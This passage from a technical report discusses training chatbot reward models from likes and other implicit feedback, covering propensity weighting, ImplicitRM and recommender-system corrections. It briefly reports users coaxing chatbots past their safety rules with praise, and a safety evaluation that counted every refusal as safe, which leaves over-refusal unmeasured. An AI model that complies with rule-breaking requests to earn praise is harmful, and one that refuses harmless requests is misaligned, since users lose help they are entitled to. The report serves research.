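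The model trained on the original data had an F-score of 64.1 on the original test labels but 47.6 on the corrected ones. A held-out set with the same omissions as the training data makes a model look better than it is, which is another reason to have people rate a random sample of responses.

### Unjudged passages in search

A search model can learn to rank passages from questions that are each paired with a passage marked as relevant. Training treats other passages as negatives and teaches the model to rank the marked one above them. In MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search questions, each question has an average of 1.1 marked passages out of 8.8 million.

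A random unmarked passage is almost never relevant. But developers often train on hard negatives, the unmarked passages that an existing search model ranks highest, because random ones are too easy to reject. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, inspected top-ranked unmarked passages by hand and found that 70% of them were relevant. The share of wrong labels therefore depends on how the developer picks the negatives. A developer who used the highest-scoring unrated responses as hard negatives for a reward model would likewise risk labeling good responses as bad.

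To train RocketQA, Qu and colleagues filtered the hard negatives with a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only the passages it confidently rejected. *Condenser* (2021) reports that RocketQA's performance dropped a lot without this filter. But both Condenser's search model and an ordinary BERT model improved when trained on unfiltered hard negatives. The paper suggests that its hard negatives were of higher quality, so filtering may matter less when a better model picks the negatives.

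Language models can now do the checking. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o mini look for relevant passages among the hard negatives of popular training datasets, and GPT-4o confirm what it found. More than half of the MS MARCO questions had at least one false negative, compared with about 3% in a dataset of scientific papers. The researchers then trained two search models, the small E5 and one built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are averages over 16 test datasets, on a scale where 100 means a perfect ranking of the top ten results:

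| Treatment of false negatives | E5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as negatives | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Remove them | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 51.8 |

Correction also helps a larger model, but only modestly. Qwen's gain came entirely from the new positives, since removing the wrong labels alone did not help. Relabeling with only the cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, was nearly sufficient and brought E5 to 51.4. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open-source language models instead.

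These studies test pseudo-labels from a stronger model, not a corrected loss. The recent benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues compares corrected losses, but on images and numerical features, so it does not show whether they still help with large language models.

### From topics to the quality of responses

Few of the unlabeled documents in the newsgroup tests were hidden positives, whereas 57.4% of the unrated responses in the log of 10,000 are good. The corrections therefore have to account for a much larger share of hidden positives in chatbot data, and their near-perfect results on web pages and protein records are a poor guide to how well they will work there.

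A post's topic, such as hockey, is also close to a matter of fact, whereas the quality of a response varies by degree and users can disagree about it. This limits what a reward model can learn from reliable negatives. In a chatbot's log, the responses least like the liked ones would probably be broken or off-topic. A reward model trained on likes and these negatives would learn to tell good responses from terrible ones, which naive negative labeling already does fairly well, but it would learn little about the difference between good and excellent responses.

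Most of these experiments hid labels at random, and the spy method depends on that because the spies' scores are a guide to the hidden positives' scores only if the marked positives resemble the hidden ones. Users rarely like a valid refusal, so few of the spies would be refusals. Most valid refusals could then score below the threshold, and step 4 would count them as likely negatives even though they are good responses.

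## What if some good responses are likelier to be rated than others?

When users like some kinds of good response more readily than others, the liked responses are not a random sample of the good ones, and the PU risk estimate can be far from the true risk.

Suppose the log of 10,000 responses is half factual answers and half casual chat, with 3,000 good and 2,000 bad responses of each kind. Users like a good factual answer with probability 0.18 and a good piece of chat with probability 0.02. They still leave 600 likes, but 540 are on factual answers.

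A classifier accepts 90% of the good factual answers, 50% of the good chat responses and 20% of the bad responses. It makes 300 + 1,500 + 800 = 2,600 mistakes, so its true error is 26%. But it accepts 86% of the liked responses because most of them are factual answers, so the PU risk is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.86 = 6.8%.

### Weighting each like by its propensity

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, worked out how much weight each like should get. If a good chat response has a 2% chance of being liked, each like on chat represents 50 good chat responses on average, 49 of them unrated. Naive negative labeling counts those 49 as bad. The correction counts the liked response as 50 good responses and subtracts 49 from the count of bad ones.

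In general, a liked response gets a weight of 1/e(x) as a good example and 1 − 1/e(x), which is negative or zero, as a bad one. An unrated response counts once as bad. With ℓ(r, 1) and ℓ(r, 0) as before, the propensity-weighted risk is

R_e = (1/n) Σ { s · [ℓ(r, 1)/e(x) + (1 − 1/e(x)) · ℓ(r, 0)] + (1 − s) · ℓ(r, 0) }.

A good response receives a like with probability e and stays unrated with probability 1 − e. Its average contribution is therefore

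e · [ℓ(r, 1)/e + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ(r, 0)] + (1 − e) · ℓ(r, 0)
= ℓ(r, 1) − (1 − e) · ℓ(r, 0) + (1 − e) · ℓ(r, 0)
= ℓ(r, 1).

A bad response never receives a like, so it always contributes ℓ(r, 0). On average, each response contributes what it would if the developer knew its true quality, so the average value of R_e equals the true loss.

In the example, the classifier accepts 5,000 responses, all of which are initially counted as mistakes. It accepts 486 of the liked factual answers and rejects 54. Dividing the difference, 432, by 0.18 gives 2,400 mistakes to subtract. It accepts 30 of the liked chat responses and rejects 30, so these cancel out. That leaves 2,600 mistakes, which is the correct number.

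R_e reduces to the ordinary PU risk when e(x) is the same for every good response, and to naive negative labeling when the developer sets e(x) to 1 everywhere. The developer doesn't need to estimate π separately, because the weights 1/e(x) on the likes add up, on average, to the number of good responses.

Standard inverse-propensity weighting, which statisticians use to correct surveys, would drop the unrated responses and divide each observed rating by its propensity. Bekker and colleagues point out that this cannot work here because bad responses have no chance of being liked, so no observed rating can represent them.

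### Small propensities and wrong estimates

The estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot. In the example, its standard error is about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if every good response had a propensity of 0.1. More than 90% of the variance comes from the 60 likes on chat, because each one adds 50 good responses to the estimated count. With a propensity of 0.001, each like would add 1,000.

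Bekker and colleagues state a bound on this error that does not depend on the propensities:

√(δ² ln(2/η)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − η,

where δ is the largest possible loss. For the example, this gives 1.4 points with 95% probability, which cannot be right when the standard error is 4.0. The proof leaves out the factor 1/e(x), by which the weights can enlarge a response's contribution. Dividing the bound by the smallest propensity repairs it, but 1.4 points then becomes 68, too loose to be useful.

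Developers also have to estimate the propensities. If ê(x) is the estimate, the true loss minus the average estimated loss is

(1/n) Σ over good responses of (1 − e(x)/ê(x)) · [ℓ(r, 1) − ℓ(r, 0)].

Only the propensities of good responses matter. Estimating a propensity at half its true value counts a good response twice, and estimating it at a tenth counts the response ten times. Overestimates do less damage because even the highest possible estimate, 1, only gives the same result as naive negative labeling.

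With the yes/no loss and enough data, the reward model's predicted probability becomes (e(x)/ê(x)) · P(y = 1 | x), as long as this product is below 1. The ranking stays correct if every propensity estimate is off by the same factor, but chat responses move up if the developer underestimates their propensity and not that of factual answers.

In *Bagging Propensity Weighting*, De Block and Bekker (2022) propose bagging as a more robust way to use these weights. Bagging combines models trained on random resamples of the data.

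### Normalizing the weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, rescale the weights of the marked examples so that they add up to 1:

ω_i = (1/e(x_i)) / Σ_j (1/e(x_j)).

They then put weighted averages into the PU risk. With G⁺_ω = Σ ω_i ℓ(r_i, 1) and G⁻_ω = Σ ω_i ℓ(r_i, 0), summed over the marked examples, the loss is

R_PUe = πG⁺_ω + U⁻ − πG⁻_ω.

An error that halves all the propensities now cancels out, but the developer again needs to know π. Normalizing also introduces a small bias. Let N be the true number of good responses and W = Σ 1/e(x) be the estimate of N from the weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that normalizing changes the average of ℓ(r, 1) − ℓ(r, 0) over the good responses by at most 2δ · |W − N|/W, so the bias disappears as W approaches N.

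They also repeat Bekker and colleagues' bound, omitting the same factor, and add a term for the error in an ordinary PU risk when labeling is uneven. That term is 2πδ times the unlabeled share of the data. For the example it comes to 113 percentage points, so it is little help in estimating the actual error of 19 points.

Normalizing the weights doesn't remove the instability caused by rare likes. In the example, the standard error is about 4.2 points with normalized weights and a known π, because the 60 likes on chat still account for half the total weight.

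In the tests on images, Wang, Chen and colleagues marked some kinds of positive example much more often than others. On CIFAR-10, where the positives were vehicles, 72% of the 1,000 labels went to one of the four vehicle classes and 3% to another. These are the average accuracies over six runs:

| | No weights | Estimated propensities | True propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, PU risk with floor | 87.8% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
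| CIFAR-10, PU risk with floor | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Dist-PU | 84.5% | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| Alzheimer's scans, PU risk with floor | 69.2% | 69.4% | unknown |
| Alzheimer's scans, Dist-PU | 69.7% | 70.5% | unknown |

The gain on digits is large, but the gains on medical scans are about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. On digits, leaving out the normalization lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 91.0%. When the labels on CIFAR-10 were spread evenly, the weights made almost no difference (91.8% with them, 91.9% without).

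PUe's way of estimating propensities is a problem for chatbot data. It trains a network to distinguish marked examples from unlabeled ones, with a penalty if the outputs don't add up to the number of marks. The network learns the chance of a mark, e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), instead of the propensity e(x). The two are nearly the same when every example is clearly positive or clearly negative, as with digits and vehicles, but they differ for responses of mixed quality. Dividing the number of likes on each kind of response by the chance of a like gives the total number of responses of that kind, good and bad. With perfect predictions, every kind that ever receives a like would therefore look equally good, and the reward model would learn nothing about quality.

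### How ImplicitRM splits a missing like

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for language-model feedback such as copying, liking and sharing. It estimates quality and propensity together. They describe a copy as the product of two hidden events. The user has to be satisfied with the response, and the user has to be in a position to act on it:

observed copy = satisfied × acts.

The method trains two small networks. One outputs q(x), the estimated chance that the response is good, and the other outputs t(x), the estimated chance that the user acts. Wang and colleagues assume that these events are independent given the features x, so t(x) is used as e(x).

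Every response then belongs to one of four groups. A copied response is certainly good, with a user who acted. An uncopied response could belong to any of the other three groups, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities. The last column shows them for an uncopied response with q = 0.9 and t = 0.05:

| Group | Copied? | Probability if uncopied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, user acts | Yes | 0 | 0 |
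| Good, user does not act | No | q(1 − t)/(1 − qt) | 89.5% |
| Bad, user acts | No | (1 − q)t/(1 − qt) | 0.5% |
| Bad, user does not act | No | (1 − q)(1 − t)/(1 − qt) | 9.9% |

The third group contains users who would have copied a good answer but got a bad one. In practice, ImplicitRM adds a small constant to each numerator, and three times that constant to the denominator, to keep the calculation stable.

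Adding up the groups gives two weights for each response. Let w be the probability that it is good and v the probability that the user acts. Both are 1 for a copied response. For an uncopied one,

w = q(1 − t)/(1 − qt) and v = t(1 − q)/(1 − qt).

The two losses are ordinary yes/no losses with these weights in place of labels:

L_quality = −E[w log q(x) + (1 − w) log(1 − q(x))]
L_action = −E[v log t(x) + (1 − v) log(1 − t(x))]

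Training alternates between estimating the groups and updating the networks:

1. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response, and its internal state at the last token becomes x.
2. The two networks compute q(x) and t(x) for a batch of responses.
3. The formulas above turn these into w and v.
4. The algorithm holds w and v fixed and takes one training step on each loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next batch.

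After training, the developer keeps q(x) as the reward model. The training method is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Bekker and colleagues had already used the same formula for w in their algorithm, SAR-EM, with logistic regressions instead of neural networks.

### Tests on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues did not use real copies. They started with three datasets that have explicit labels: helpfulness in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split the labels at the median into good and bad, and hid some of the good ones. This table shows R², the share of the variance in the true labels that each reward model explained:

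| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive negative labeling | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Standard inverse weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| PU risk | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| PU risk with floor | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Standard inverse weighting did worse than naive negative labeling on HelpSteer and barely better on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues had adapted it to treat unlabeled responses as negative, but without the negative weights that cancel the resulting errors.

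ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but SelectMix had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM also beat naive negative labeling with five other language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, raising R² from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.613 to 0.806 with Qwen3-32B.

These tests provide little evidence about uneven labeling because Wang and colleagues hid the labels at random, and the ordinary PU risk already handles that case. ImplicitRM's lead over the PU risk must have another cause, such as less noisy training or a poor choice of π for the PU risk.

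On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than that of naive negative labeling when 10% of good responses kept their labels, but only about 0.10 higher when 90% did. Much of the larger gap probably arises because the naive model's scores are too low. If half of all responses are good and a tenth of the good ones keep their labels, a naive model that perfectly separates good from bad predicts 0.1 for the good ones and 0 for the others. Its R² is −0.62, and dividing its predictions by 0.1 would raise that to 1.

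An experiment on training language models is more informative about ranking. Wang and colleagues used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies with GRPO for 20 steps. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged what share of the policies' answers to harmful requests were safe:

| Policy and test | Naive | SelectMix | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
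| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 90.8% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrongReject | 92.2% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuardMix | 80.9% | 86.7% | 89.7% |

A constant factor in the rewards cancels out under GRPO, so the higher safety scores suggest that ImplicitRM also ranked answers better. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have scored 100%. The experiment did not measure whether the policies still answered harmless questions.

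Wang and colleagues also tested ImplicitRM with parts removed, but the results are unusable. The text and the table contradict each other on which variant ignores hidden good responses and which ignores uneven propensity. The text also says that one variant sets the probability of the "good, user does not act" group to zero. That would turn L_quality into naive negative labeling, which had an R² of 0.554 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the reported R² for this variant is 0.685.

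### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that L_quality equals the true loss on average if the group probabilities are correct. The proof is sound. For example, if a response is 90% likely to be good and has a propensity of 0.05, it gets a like 4.5% of the time and counts as fully good. The rest of the time it counts as 89.5% good. The average is 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.895 ≈ 0.9, which matches the response's 90% chance of being good.

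But calculating the group probabilities requires the true quality and the true propensity, which are what the method is trying to learn. The log reveals only their product, and many pairs have the same product:

| q | t | Chance of a like | Chance that an unrated one is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 26.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 100% |

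All four rows fit the log equally well, and ImplicitRM's training does not move the estimate away from any of them. In the second row, the average weight is 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.267 = 0.3, so the next training step gives the same estimate of 30%. The small stabilizing constants shift these values slightly, but not toward the truth. The last row is the case Bekker and colleagues warned about when they noted that a loss with these weights is zero for a model that calls every response good.

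The third row swaps quality and propensity. If the whole model makes this swap, q(x) ranks responses by how readily users act on them. ImplicitRM's two networks have the same architecture and inputs, and exchanging q and t turns one loss into the other, so the likelihood cannot determine which network represents quality. In the simulations, q(x) still ended up representing quality, so something else must have determined this, such as the starting values or when training was stopped.

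### What can separate quality from propensity?

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that quality and propensity can be separated if each is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features and the weights for quality are larger in total than those for propensity. Without the second assumption, only two solutions fit the chance of a like, the true one and the one that swaps quality and propensity. The data cannot confirm that assumption, and it would be wrong for users whose likes depend more on tone than on correctness.

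*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) makes the same assumption but treats the two curves differently during training. In each round, its algorithm uses spies to find unlabeled examples that are probably positive, estimates propensity from those and the marked ones, and refits the model of quality. On 20 datasets, the algorithm did about as well as earlier methods or better. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) instead gives the annotation process a different mathematical form from the classifier. None of these results carries over to networks as flexible as ImplicitRM's, which can represent many more than two splits.

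Some assumptions remove the ambiguity but also most of the need for a correction. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) propose two sets of assumptions in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*. As Wang, Chen and colleagues summarize them, the first requires that positive and negative examples never overlap, so any kind of response that ever gets a like would always be good. The second makes propensity proportional to quality, e(x) = k · P(y = 1 | x), and requires an example that is known to be positive. The chance of a like is then k · P(y = 1 | x)², so the developer can take a square root to find quality. But in that case the likes already rank responses correctly, and the correction changes only the gaps between scores.

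Features that affect quality but not propensity are more useful. Bekker and colleagues assume that propensity depends on only some of the features. Suppose a good answer's chance of being liked depends only on the type of request and the warmth of the answer. Then, within a group of equally warm answers to the same type of request, all the good ones have the same propensity, so the methods for random labeling apply. These methods still need one of the usual assumptions about π, for example that each group contains some kind of answer that is always good.

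SAR-EM fits both models at once instead of handling each group separately. Bekker and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, adding two or four artificial features that determined the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better than naive negative labeling and two methods that assume random labeling. Those two methods sometimes did worse than naive negative labeling. They are designed to accept the right share of examples, so when they accept the wrong ones they produce false positives as well as false negatives. But the researchers told SAR-EM which features determined the propensity, and a chatbot developer would have to guess.

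An estimate of a response's propensity, or its chance of being rated, can fail if the log omits something that affects rating, such as whether the user read the answer. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modeling becomes impossible if labeling depends on variables missing from the data. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers over 1,336 multi-turn tasks. Adding these traces raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% at predicting which of two answers a worker preferred. The researchers used the traces to predict preference, but a developer could also use mouse data to estimate propensity, since a user who never scrolled past the first paragraph was unlikely to rate the whole answer.

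Explicit labels are the most dependable way to tell whether one kind of response gets fewer likes because fewer are good or because good ones are less likely to be liked. As in the audit of the whole log, dividing the like rate by the share of good responses gives the propensity, and Kumagai and colleagues note that this works separately for each set of features. In the example, 10.8% of factual answers and 1.2% of chat responses have likes. If people label a random 200 of each kind and find that 60% of each are good, the propensities are 0.108/0.6 = 0.18 and 0.012/0.6 = 0.02. The standard error for chat is about 14% of the estimate, mostly because the estimate is based on only 60 likes. The audit needs to cover only broad kinds of response. The likes can then help to distinguish good from bad within each kind, provided that all good responses of that kind have the same propensity.

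A developer can also control part of the propensity by choosing at random which users to ask for a rating. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a similar case in medicine, where the propensity is the chance that a doctor tests a patient multiplied by the chance that the record keeps a positive result. For a chatbot, it would be the chance that a user is asked multiplied by the chance that the user answers. The developer knows the first chance exactly but must still account for who ignores the request. Users who answer can also report bad responses, which provides the missing negative labels. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that asking too often lowers satisfaction, so requests would have to be rare.

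Developers who only need a threshold may not have to estimate propensities. *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration* adjusts the classifier's threshold under a different assumption about labeling. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the responses.

### When the marked responses are not good

All these methods assume that a marked response is good. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found reasons to doubt this in two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Reading examples, the researchers found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage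 it.

Detecting praise or complaints in a user's next message adds errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. The model classified only 55% of the turns correctly as positive, negative or no feedback. When it only had to detect whether a turn contained any feedback, 61% of the turns it flagged did, and it found 36% of all the turns with feedback.

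They also trained two language models with KTO on responses that had drawn positive or negative feedback. With LMSYS feedback, Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a test of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with LMSYS feedback but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat feedback. Because the training used both praise and complaints, these results don't isolate the effect of false praise.

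Propensity weighting makes likes on bad responses more harmful. Suppose users like bad chat responses with probability 0.005. The 2,000 bad chat responses receive 10 likes, which is only 1.6% of all likes in the log. But each like on chat has a weight of 50, so those 10 count as 500 good responses, or 7.7% of the total weight. ImplicitRM has the same weakness, because it assigns every copied response to the good group with certainty. Wang and colleagues leave noisy positive feedback, such as misclicks, to future work.

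## What have recommender systems learned about missing feedback?

Recommender systems choose films, songs or products for each user, and their developers have worked with missing feedback since long before chatbots. A music service can record which songs a user played, but not which of the others the user would have disliked. A user who never clicked an item may have seen it and not wanted it, or may never have seen it.

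### Seen and skipped, or never seen

Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, treat a click much as ImplicitRM treats a copied response:

click = seen × relevant,

where an item is relevant if the user would want it. Let x now stand for a pair of one user and one item, and q(x) for the chance that the item is relevant. The propensity e(x) is then the chance that the user saw the item, and the chance of a click is e(x) · q(x).

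Suppose that a shop has 10,000 pairs of users and items, of which 6,000 are relevant, and displays a random tenth of them:

| | Clicked | Seen, not clicked | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 600 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

Of the 9,400 pairs without a click, 57.4% are relevant, which matches the share of good responses among the unrated ones in the log of 10,000. But if the shop records what it displayed, it can set aside the 9,000 unseen pairs and train on the other 1,000, whose labels are all correct, both good and bad. Such a record doesn't help a chatbot developer, because users saw every response in the log. The uncertainty there comes from users who read a good answer and don't rate it.

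A missing click on a seen item is also stronger evidence than a missing like. Shoppers have to click to get the product, whereas chatbot users already have the answer and get nothing more by liking it. Real shoppers skip some things they would have enjoyed, so some of the 400 would be relevant in practice. In preference learning, the closest match to an unseen item is a draft that a policy wrote but the developer never displayed.

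### Lower weights and rankings

Pan and colleagues (2008), in *One-Class Collaborative Filtering*, described two extreme treatments. "All missing as negative" assumes that users dislike everything they haven't clicked, which is naive negative labeling. "All missing as unknown" assumes that a missing click carries no information. With r(x) as the predicted score and a squared loss, they are

- all missing as negative: Σ over clicked (r(x) − 1)² + Σ over unclicked r(x)²
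- all missing as unknown: Σ over clicked (r(x) − 1)²

A model can minimize the second loss by giving every item a score of 1. Pan and colleagues looked for a compromise, either by giving missing pairs less weight or by using only a sample of them as negatives.

In the same year, Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed weighted matrix factorization, which counts every missing pair as a low-confidence negative. Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get r(x). Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, write the loss as

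Σ over clicked (r(x) − 1)² + α · Σ over all pairs r(x)² + a penalty on large numbers.

The weight α is usually below 1. The training algorithm alternates between solving for the users' numbers and solving for the items' numbers. A shortcut keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of missing pairs.

Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which dates from 2009, uses comparisons instead. It assumes that a user prefers an item i that they clicked to an item j that they didn't, and minimizes

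−log σ(r(u, i) − r(u, j))

over such pairs for each user u. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, except that no person made the comparison. BPR doesn't require unclicked items to have a score near zero, but it still pushes a relevant item that the user never saw below the clicked ones.

### Modeling whether the user saw the item

Exposure matrix factorization (ExpoMF), from *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015), estimates the chance that the user saw each item. *SamWalker++* (2020) gives a compact version of the model, in which a user who has seen an item clicks it with a probability that depends on taste, and a user who hasn't seen it almost never clicks. Each missing click then counts as a negative only to the extent that the user probably saw the item:

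weight = 1 for a click, and e(1 − q)/(1 − eq) for a missing click.

A missing click can be weighted by the probability that the user saw the film and didn't like it. If 40% of users see a film and half would like it, a missing click has a weight of 0.25. If only 5% see a film that 90% would like, the weight is 0.005. ImplicitRM computes the same probability for a user who could have acted on a response but didn't.

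Saito and colleagues apply the propensity-weighted risk, which counts each click as 1/e(x) relevant user-item pairs, where e(x) is the probability that the user saw the item. This method assumes that the developer knows e(x) and that every relevant item has some chance of being seen.

The table applies these methods to the two films, using a squared loss for all except BPR. It gives the scores that a fully flexible model would reach with unlimited data:

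| Treatment | Film A: 50% relevant, 40% see it | Film B: 90% relevant, 5% see it |
|---|---|---|
| All missing as negative | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| All missing as unknown | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, α = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| BPR (up to a constant) | −1.39 | −3.06 |
| Exposure model, correct e and q in the weights | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Propensity-corrected, correct e | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Propensity-corrected, e raised to at least 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

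Lower weights and BPR change the items' scores but not their order, because both still rank items by their chance of a click. Only methods that account for exposure put film B first.

Saito and colleagues argue that the exposure model's loss is biased too. Their proof, however, uses the same weight whether or not the user clicked, although the weight after a click is always 1. With the correct weights, the average loss for a pair is

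e(x) · [q(x) · ℓ(r, 1) + (1 − q(x)) · ℓ(r, 0)],

which is the true loss multiplied by the chance of being seen. A flexible model would still learn the right score for every pair. A factorization has limited capacity, so this loss makes it fit popular items at the expense of rare ones, which is the practical problem that Saito and colleagues point out.

The propensity-corrected loss gives rare items their full weight but is noisier. Each pair contributes variance proportional to q(1/e − q), which is 1.0 for film A and 17.2 for film B. Saito and colleagues therefore raise very small propensities to a minimum chosen between 0.01 and 0.1. A minimum of 0.1 cuts film B's variance to 4.3, but it also halves the film's estimated relevance to 45%, so film A ranks first again.

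The developer also has to estimate e(x). Saito and colleagues take the ratio of an item's clicks to those of the most popular item and use its square root. This makes the correction cautious. If one song has 100 times as many clicks as another, the correction reduces its average advantage from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. It never reverses that average advantage, so the less popular song can rank above the more popular one only for particular users.

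### Tests on randomly chosen songs and coats

Ordinary click logs cannot show whether such a correction works, because the test clicks depend on exposure just as the training clicks do. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* reports that ExpoMF beat weighted factorization on four datasets of clicks, check-ins, bookmarks and listening, and did even better when it used locations or document content to predict exposure. These results have the same limitation, since all four datasets record only what people chose to do.

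Two datasets avoid this problem by including ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3 contains about 312,000 ratings that 15,400 users gave to 1,000 songs during normal use, and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Coat, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) introduced, comes from a simulated online shop where people looked for the coat they most wanted to buy. Its 290 participants rated an average of 24 coats each in the ordinary part and 16 random ones in the test part. The random ratings serve the same purpose as an audit of randomly chosen responses.

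Researchers usually simulate click data from ratings by counting ratings of 4 or 5 as clicks and everything else as missing, as *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022) does for both of its datasets. A song that a user rated 1 then looks the same as a song the user never heard.

Saito and colleagues tested their loss on Yahoo! R3 in this way. They measured how well each method ranked the random songs, using discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which gives more credit for relevant items near the top. For the top five songs, their method's DCG was 20.4% higher than ExpoMF's. On the 500 least popular songs, it was 11.8% higher than the best alternative's, although ExpoMF was better at picking the single top song of these. In a simulation based on film ratings, where they knew the true propensities, the correction always beat naive negative labeling. It helped least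 when exposure was most uneven, because the weights then made the loss very noisy.

The same two datasets also provide evidence about predicting the ratings themselves, where the developer has low ratings as well as high ones. *Recommendations as Treatments* found that weighting each rating by its inverse propensity clearly beat ordinary factorization on both. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, checked what such corrections cost on ordinary data. These are the mean squared errors, so lower is better:

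| | Yahoo! R3, ordinary ratings | Yahoo! R3, random songs | Coat, ordinary ratings | Coat, random coats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.539 | 1.938 | 1.123 | 1.287 |
| Ratings reweighted by their estimated chance of being given | 1.720 | 1.694 | 1.294 | 1.192 |
| BPL | 1.469 | 0.991 | 1.104 | 1.037 |

Reweighting improved predictions for random items but worsened them for the items that users normally rate. A service that wants to predict its users' next choices may therefore do better without it.

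Kang and colleagues' own method, bias-adaptive distillation, treats unrated pairs differently depending on how likely the user is to rate them. For the pairs most likely to be rated (the top 1% on Yahoo! R3 and the top 25% on Coat), the model learns from the predictions of a second model trained without any correction, with a penalty for overconfidence. For the other pairs, it learns from its own predictions only when they agree with those of a running average of its earlier versions. The model also learns to represent rated and unrated pairs in similar ways.

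Without the penalty, the error on random songs rose from 0.991 to 2.258, which is worse than with no correction.

Some of the improvement on Yahoo! R3 may come from predicting lower ratings overall rather than from ranking songs better. Kang and colleagues note that random items tend to get lower ratings, and that this difference is much larger for Yahoo! R3 than for Coat. A model can therefore reduce its squared error on the random songs by lowering all its predictions for them, without improving the ranking. This problem does not affect Saito and colleagues' DCG results, because DCG measures ranking.

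### What a well-tuned baseline can do

Rendle and colleagues found that many comparisons had underestimated weighted factorization, which makes no attempt to model exposure. They took four public benchmarks on which it had done poorly and tuned it by hand, in particular the weight α, the penalty and the length of the lists of numbers. The table shows recall for the top 20 recommendations, roughly the share of a user's hidden choices that the model found:

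| | MovieLens 20M (films) | Million Song Data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted factorization, earlier result | 0.360 | 0.211 |
| Weighted factorization, tuned | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network | 0.395 | 0.266 |
| RecVAE, a newer neural network | 0.414 | 0.276 |
| EASE, a simple linear model | 0.391 | 0.333 |

Tuning improved the old method by more than most methods differed from each other. No competing method beat it on every measure across these two datasets.

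The best values of α were 0.1 for the films and 0.02 for the songs. Each missing pair counted for much less than a click, but there were so many that their total weight was about 27 times that of the clicks for films and 14 times for songs. A developer who uses unrated responses as weak negatives should check their total weight as well as the weight of each one.

These benchmarks hide some of each user's recorded choices and test whether the model can find them. A model scores well by predicting what users will both come across and choose, so the benchmarks do not contradict the results on random songs. But they suggest that a new correction's lead over weighted factorization means little unless the researchers tuned both methods with equal care. Saito and colleagues tuned theirs, trying click weights from 1 to 100 and lists of up to 200 numbers.

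### Click corrections at Baidu

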